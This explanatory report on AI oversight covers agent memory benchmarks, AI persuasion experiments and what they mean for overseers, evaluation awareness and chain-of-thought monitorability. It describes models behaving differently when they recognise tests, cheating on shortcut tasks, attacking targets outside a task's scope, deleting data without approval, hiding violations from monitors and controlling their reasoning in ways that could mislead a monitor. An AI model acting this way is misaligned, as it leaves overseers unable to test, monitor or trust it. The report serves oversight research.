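| What the question tests | Codex searching about 500 records | Codex given only the relevant records |
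|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, such as a page's layout | 78% | 99% |
| How the site changes after an action | 65% | 95% |
| The steps of a common task | 61% | 82% |
| Recurring problems on that site | 52% | 52% |

On most questions, the agent seems to have struggled mainly to find the right record. On recurring problems, having the right record made no difference, so the agent probably had trouble drawing the right lesson from it. An experienced colleague is especially useful for this kind of knowledge. The comparison is rough, because a smaller model wrote the answers in the middle column and the last column leaves out questions with false premises. Codex also ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a frontier model would probably do better.

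Wu and colleagues don't report human scores. Reading 115 million tokens would take a person about three years full-time, but someone who had done the 500 tasks would have learned many of the answers along the way.

Other tests also find agents weak at learning from experience. *The Agent's First Day* places them in a simulated workplace as trainees and reports significant deficiencies in how they explore and in what they learn from one task to the next. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* uses sequences of related tasks, so a system should improve as it goes. The sequences cover six fields, including software engineering and disease outbreak forecasting, and in one of them a system can learn how a codebase is organised. The benchmark's developers are still establishing how well people do on some of the tasks.

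### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, so they need to remember what earlier moves revealed. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with human testers.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reports results for the same model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it replaces earlier material with a summary when a conversation gets too long (compaction).

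| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and the better run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness.

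In the Standard column, the no-reasoning setting also beat the low-reasoning setting. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines how memory affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to a sixth.

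A low score on the Standard harness can therefore reflect what the harness discards more than what the model can learn. But the model also affects the score, because it could write anything in its notes and a better note-taker would have lost less. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Sol's score of 38.3 percent, although on a different set of games, suggests that good memory settings aren't enough on their own.

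Harness makers have an interest in reporting large gains from their harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16 percent with the official one. Without independent confirmation, the claim is weak evidence. Comparisons between models can also mislead. Many reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

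ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on these games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Participants had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking, so the Provider Adapter is probably the fairer comparison. However, both harnesses test memory only within a game, while a person who came back a month later would still remember something about how to play.

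A harness update can therefore greatly increase what an agent can do without giving overseers a new model to evaluate. Memory settings are also still changing. In Codex, Astra can now keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this experimental feature because each round of compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed.

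### Memory that an overseer can read

Poor memory limits what agents can do, but the way they currently store information helps their overseers. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists memory as one of five sources of information for overseers. As long as memories are text, an overseer can read what an agent kept from its last session, correct a mistaken note, or delete one that is causing trouble, none of which is possible with an employee's memory.

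Separate sessions don't share experience by default. If an agent finds a harmful shortcut in one session, agents in other sessions won't learn it unless they receive it in a note or message, as happened when agents exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack. An overseer can start several sessions with the same notes to see whether a problem happens again.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that logs and written reasoning make agents' work easier to audit than equivalent work by people. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical with employees, and few employees would accept it.

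Text can still be hard to understand. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Someone who knows the game can work out that this means changing the lengths of numbered mechanisms, but similar notes on an unfamiliar project could take a long time to decipher.

The Provider Adapter gave the model better memory but left outside testers with less to read. ARC Prize could read Astra's notes but not the private reasoning that the adapter preserved. OpenAI runs monitors on its models' reasoning, so it can see more than an outside tester can.

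### Vectors and changing weights

Taylor names two changes that could remove these advantages. Future systems might store memories as vectors, or keep updating their weights between sessions.

A model could store an experience as vectors (lists of numbers) and use them later without turning them into words, which might preserve details that written notes lose. An overseer who opened the memory would see only numbers and might not know which ones to delete. Many systems, including some in Wu and colleagues' test, already use vectors to find stored passages, but the passages are still text that a person can read.

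Updating the weights would also make it harder to know which model is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its weights are no longer the ones its developer evaluated. The developer could restore an old version, but would lose everything useful the assistant had learned since. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues criticise current evaluations for treating AI systems as if they stayed the same after release.

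Research on continual learning, in which a system keeps improving through experience, is progressing, mostly with small models. A central problem is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material damages what a model already knew. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, proposes addressing this by giving a model regular periods offline.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method. During use, the model holds new information in short-term memory. It then stops taking input while the system transfers that information into unused weights, leaving the older ones intact. Finally, the model generates practice examples that mix subjects and trains on the most useful ones. In one experiment, a model learned to translate a series of new languages and lost almost none of its ability in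 the earlier ones. Another experiment tested a model on mathematics. That model had 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

According to Inc. Russia, a Georgia Tech method called Synapse trains models on generated news articles and questions about new events. In tests with invented events, it raised the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma 3 to 79 percent, compared with 54 percent for another method. But the updated models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in an external database worked better.

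The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a more direct approach, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. It submitted three edits in eight sessions. The best one raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up, and smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the result, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

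These experiments fall far short of producing a frontier model that learns reliably from months of work. Google Research still describes deployed models as "largely static". But learning on the job is one of the clearest advantages people have left, so developers have a strong reason to keep working on it. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to preserve text-based memory where possible and to keep logs complete enough to reproduce worrying behaviour.

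### What an overseer remembers

An overseer can remember a project for months, including decisions nobody wrote down. They may recognise a shortcut that caused trouble months earlier, even if the agent now using it has no record of that. But an overseer remembers only what they have seen, and nobody can follow thousands of sessions at once. If a problem leaves one small sign in each of a thousand sessions, a person who reads five of them will probably miss the pattern. Taylor lists detecting such diffuse patterns among the neglected areas of oversight research.

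An overseer could ask a coding agent to search the records, as Wu and colleagues did with Codex. Each question took three minutes, far less than reading the records would, but about three in ten answers were wrong. The overseer would therefore need to check the passages the agent found and would still have to think of the right question.

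## Persuasion in conversation

An overseer who doesn't have time to search an agent's records can ask the agent what it did. The answer helps only if the overseer can tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. Researchers have measured how well models change people's minds, mostly about politics and general knowledge. In early experiments, models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. By 2026 they were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in writing.

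### Early comparisons with ordinary people

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, including their age, education and political affiliation.

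Without those facts, GPT-4 persuaded participants about as well as people did. The odds that a participant moved towards their opponent's view were 22 percent higher against GPT-4 than against a person, but the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to 77 percent higher. When GPT-4 had the facts, the odds were 81 percent higher than against a person without them. People given the facts did no better than people without them.

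It is less clear that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that it was significantly more persuasive with them than without them, but they had made a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The correction does not change the finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had the facts.

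The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of these debates, so it wrote less than its human opponents. Later experiments suggest that this instruction could have removed much of its advantage.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, an incentive earlier studies had rarely offered.

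Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. In a second experiment, however, DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform the first experiment's human persuaders overall, although it was better at persuading people to choose wrong answers.

Other studies from this period also had conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cites some in which models matched or beat people and others in which people did better, and attributes much of the variation to differences in context. The human persuaders in these experiments were mostly ordinary volunteers, so a model that narrowly beat them might not beat someone who persuades people for a living.

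### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The analysis covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The six AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken on most tests.

The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. Participants rated a proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or a model, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, after adjusting for the issue and for where each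 person started. If the final ratings of similar people averaged 50 in the control group and 60 after talking to a model, the model's effect would be 10 points.

The researchers looked for people who could beat the models. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for an average of eight hours. The best performers in these three groups could win up to £1,000.

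| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters' effect was nearly twice that of the ordinary online workers, so debating experience clearly helped. But the models moved people by about 13 points, more than one and a half times as much as the debaters did.

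Averages could hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments. The best, a debater who had received extra coaching, reached an estimated 9.9 points, below the models' average of 13.9. The models were also more persuasive than people on all ten issues.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve in practice.

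Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more of their £1 bonus, and people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave did so in larger amounts. Donations are better evidence than a rating scale because they cost the participants money, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is still an easy decision. The canvassers presumably also do much of their usual work in person, where they can use their voice and manner.

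### Why the models won

Practice against the models didn't help people much. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance, and the models still led them by 4.1 points.

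Limiting the models made much more difference. In the first experiment, debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At 240 words a minute, a model's message takes over a minute to read and a debater's takes 14 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had some of the models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. There was no measurable difference in persuasiveness between these models and the coached debaters (0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way). Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

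The limits also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims the models made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the limited models' arguments 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by the same amount. Their ratings of how well the model understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. The limited models also seemed more human.

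Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in their average persuasive effects. When they adjusted for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference between AI and people. This suggests that the models were more persuasive mostly because they made more claims, and that a person who could write as many might do equally well.

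That figure describes group averages, so it doesn't mean the number of claims predicts 89 percent of what happens in a single conversation. Persuaders also weren't randomly assigned a number of claims to make. The limited models provide the best evidence that the link is causal, but the limits changed other things too, such as how human the models seemed. It's also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

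The earlier results mostly fit this explanation. GPT-4 had no clear lead over people when it could write only a sentence or two. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote 70 words per question and human persuaders wrote 14, a five-to-one ratio similar to that between the models and the debaters. But Liu and colleagues found that length didn't clearly explain Claude's success once they took its choice of words into account. They thought its more frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" mattered more. In the newer experiments, the models used such words less often than people and still won, so a confident tone can't be the general explanation.

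### False claims work too

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which explained 75 percent of the variation between groups. So false claims seem to have helped persuaders too.

Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Software checked each claim by searching the web, and its mistakes would make participants look somewhat worse at spotting falsehoods than they were. But if people had often noticed false claims, even a fairly unreliable fact-checker should have produced a higher correlation.

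Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so a model doesn't have to say false things to be persuasive. But pushing a model to supply more information can make it less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study in *Science* that tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people. According to the news site Digit, telling models to emphasise facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did, but also less accurate. A model may run out of well-supported facts before it runs out of space, and fill the rest with weaker material.

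Listeners also had little time to think about each claim. A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and write a reply. With 12 claims, there would be 70 seconds for each, which might be enough to notice that something is odd but probably not enough to look it up.

### Text, strangers and fading effects

All the conversations were in writing. Speech would remove much of a model's speed advantage, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. Human persuaders might also do better when they can use tone of voice or meet the listener. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A friend or family doctor might do better than a debater or a model, because the listener already trusts them.

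The researchers paid volunteers about £12 an hour to have these conversations. Someone who would never agree to a political chat with a stranger might respond differently or leave. Some rules also made the human persuaders slower than they would be at work. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A professional who could paste in prepared answers would make more claims in the same time, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary campaigning.

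The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments about the same issues again, and 2,782 replied. A typical participant's conversation had taken place ten months earlier, and the most recent conversations five months earlier.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
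| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Most of AI's effect had gone, though what remained was still detectable. The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and it isn't evidence about people who talk to a model every day.

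The fading of persuasive effects matters a lot for an election campaign that starts a year before the vote. It protects an overseer much less, because someone who approves a piece of work usually decides within minutes or hours of reading about it.

### When a model explains its own work

None of these experiments tested an overseer who has to judge a model's account of what it did. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a model could sway the people who audit it, but they didn't study that danger. The quiz experiment comes closest, because its questions had right answers and Claude sometimes argued for wrong ones. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right.

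| Persuader | Correct when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

The last column is the most relevant to oversight. People got about 30 percent of the questions wrong on their own and 45 percent wrong when Claude defended the wrong answer. An overseer who was equally easy to sway would miss about 50 percent more errors after hearing the model's explanation than without it.

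An overseer who refused to listen would lose the benefit shown in the other column, where Claude improved people's answers by 12 points when it was right. It worsened them by 15 points when it was wrong. If those effects held however often Claude was right, people would do better with it than alone as long as it was right more than 55 percent of the time. Models are right far more often than that on ordinary requests, so listening usually helps. But an overseer is there partly to catch the model's errors, and listening does harm in those cases.

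People became more careful during the quiz. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each question after that, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people saw Claude defend an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. There was no such change after they saw a human persuader do the same.

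This is encouraging for overseers who work with the same model for a long time, but the effect depended on people recognising an error. Overseers working outside their field may never notice the model's errors, and so have no reason to become more careful. The analysis was also exploratory, and the model argued for wrong answers half the time, which makes it much easier to catch than a model that is rarely wrong.

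Unlike the quiz takers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, an overseer can read the logs or run the tests. A persuasive account is more dangerous on judgment tasks, where the overseer has less to check it against. Overseers also often know the subject better than a member of the public. Knowledge seems to help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points instead of 7.0 among participants who knew more about the political issue.

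The models in these experiments were also instructed to persuade. A model reporting on its work normally has no such instruction, though it might learn to write convincing reports if its training rewarded reports that graders liked. Some evidence suggests that models argue less well for things they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a test of debate as a method of scalable oversight, found support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Its questions were subjective, so the finding may not apply to reports on code. The finding also offers no protection against a sincerely mistaken model, which would be defending what it believes.

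If the political results also apply to oversight, an overseer should limit how much a model can say in its own defence and how quickly. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments was supervising the model. A company could try such limits fairly easily by requiring short reports with a maximum number of claims, each with a reference to the log entry or test result that supports it. The overseer could check this evidence before asking anything else, and the model could wait for the next question before writing more.

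A limit on claims would probably work better than a limit on words. When the models' messages were cut by four fifths, the number of claims per conversation fell by only two thirds, so the models seem to have made more claims per sentence. The limit would also have to be strict. In the experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving of that number reduces persuasion by about the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the models' effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per halving. At that rate, going from 37 to 30 would reduce it by less than 1 point.

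Even the strict limit only brought the models down to the level of a coached champion debater, who still moved people by nearly 10 points. It may be safer for overseers to look at the evidence and write down a provisional judgment before reading the model's explanation. They could then check whether the explanation contains new evidence or only a better argument. This would take more time, and it wouldn't work if they needed the explanation to understand the evidence.

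Short reports can also leave out what an overseer needs to know. If Sumner had limited the agents' comments in the Bun project to one line each, he might have had to find their workarounds in the code. A limit on the report's length therefore shouldn't apply to the underlying records, which the overseer may need to search for what the report omits.

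## Recognising tests and readable reasoning

An overseer can check a model without relying on its own account by testing it before it is used, or by reading the reasoning it wrote while it worked. A test is most informative when the model can't tell it from real work, and reasoning helps only if the model writes it down. Models have become better at recognising tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did. But overseers can also examine a model's internal activations, while employers have nothing similar for employees.

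### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to search the chain of thought for statements such as "this looks like a test". The result is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models up to five yes-or-no questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model that can't tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each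 of three large developers did better than that developer's older ones.

The results depend on which questions and transcripts are used. Questions that worked well for one model could be almost useless for another. All the models tested also rated Claude's real conversations as more natural than those of GPT and Gemini models, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking. Asking a model directly shows what it can recognise when prompted, which may differ from what it notices while working.

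The third method is to search the model's activations for signs that it is treating its situation as a test. This can reveal awareness that the model never states, but researchers need access to the model's internals and have to decide which patterns count as evidence.

Anthropic compared stated and internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that 6.5 percent of the model's turns showed only internal signs, 0.8 percent showed only stated awareness, and 0.3 percent showed both. Someone reading only the text would therefore have found about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of either kind. The internal method also missed most of the turns in which the model stated its awareness, so neither method can replace the other.

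### Rates in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. Evaluation awareness can emerge even when developers don't train for it. Li and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about tests and grading during training meant only to improve its capabilities.

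More recent figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and on two accounts of Anthropic's system cards, IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

| Model | What researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests it correctly identified | 80% |
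| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed awareness | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated awareness in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated awareness in Apollo's tests, at maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs seemed to affect a choice | 43% |

These rates measure different things, so they don't show which model is most aware. Comparing models tested by the same method is more useful. The predecessor of Opus 4.6 identified 72 percent of tests and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions. From that model to Opus 4.6, recognition rose while disclosure fell, so an overseer who looked only at what the models disclosed would have concluded that awareness was declining.

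The rate was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the internal signs were connected to something the model did. Anthropic doesn't report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema points out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new models also voiced suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

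The trend extends to Chinese companies. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why a good test result means less

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, an overseer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8 percent. If a newer version recognises 90 percent, the measured rate will be 1 percent. The new version will look eight times safer, although it behaves just as badly in real use.

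The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that, in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, special training reduced the rate of deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's models from around 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the researchers also showed that recognising tests made the models less likely to deceive, so part of the improvement may not have carried over to real use.

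*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested the effect of awareness more directly in a small experiment. Models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked partly by reminding the models to behave well.

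Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings, such as a notice denying access, in a test and in similar real coding work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Statements by the models that they were being tested appeared in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

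The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because it took the warning itself for a trick. The test cases and the real ones matched only roughly, and a model that already took warnings seriously may have been more likely to guess the purpose. Still, the results show that an overseer can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real cases than in tests.

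A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may take a harmful action because it expects no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges, and in some of them it attacked targets outside the scope of the task. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their scope. A model's claim that its environment is simulated is therefore a poor reason to dismiss what it did.

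### Attempts to correct for awareness

Developers can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal signs of that awareness and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a company deploying it, and other results changed little. That is somewhat reassuring, but the method reduced stated awareness more than unstated awareness, so the true effect could be larger. Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this in real use.

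OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final step with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for Sol. The gap was slightly wider when OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test, so those cases don't explain Astra's better result, though Astra may have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

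To see how convincing the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose wrongly 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But Astra is a stronger model and may notice flaws that Sol misses. In its reasoning, Astra mentioned tests more than three times as often as Sol did in the same tasks. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, so developers will have to keep rebuilding their tests.

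### Why written reasoning is informative

Today's models do a limited amount of computation for each token they produce. To work through a long series of steps, a model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. If a harmful action takes more steps than the model can manage internally, some of the planning should appear in its chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says monitoring works only if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the chain of thought contains the incriminating part in a form that a monitor can read.

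But a harmful action that needs no written reasoning may leave no trace in a model's chain of thought, and there are more such actions as models learn to do more without writing. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that, without a chain of thought, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out important information even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) presents evidence of monitoring failures in such tasks. For example, a model might need to write out a calculation but never mention that a hint in the question led it to choose its method.

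### How researchers score monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. In these tests the reader, called the monitor, is usually another model. A common score, described in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), multiplies the share of problem cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches every problem but clears no innocent cases, so it scores zero.

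Some tests plant a hint in a question and check whether a monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. Nobody can be sure about any single answer, because the model might have given it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains how researchers deal with this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60 percent of the time with the hint and 20 percent without it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of the 60 points, or two thirds of the hinted answers, and a good monitor should flag at least that many. A monitor that flags only half of the hinted answers scores 0.75 on this part, because half is three quarters of two thirds. If it also clears 90 percent of the cases the hint did not influence, both with and without the hint present, its overall score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68 out of 1.

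OpenAI also uses two other kinds of test. In one, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In the other, it has to predict something researchers can measure in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's chains of thought were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on monitorability at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, which left the monitor with less evidence. When the two models wrote equally long chains of thought, the gap largely closed in several tests.

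It remained in others. In one set of health questions, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the cue. Longer reasoning doesn't help much in such cases, because the argument is plausible and gives the monitor nothing to flag.

Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone. Some of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in another test, Astra scored as easier to monitor only because it hid a violation less skilfully. A monitor that could see both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

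OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought when asked, for example, to write it only in lowercase letters or without certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. This matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. The ability grew during Astra's training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning to any significant extent.

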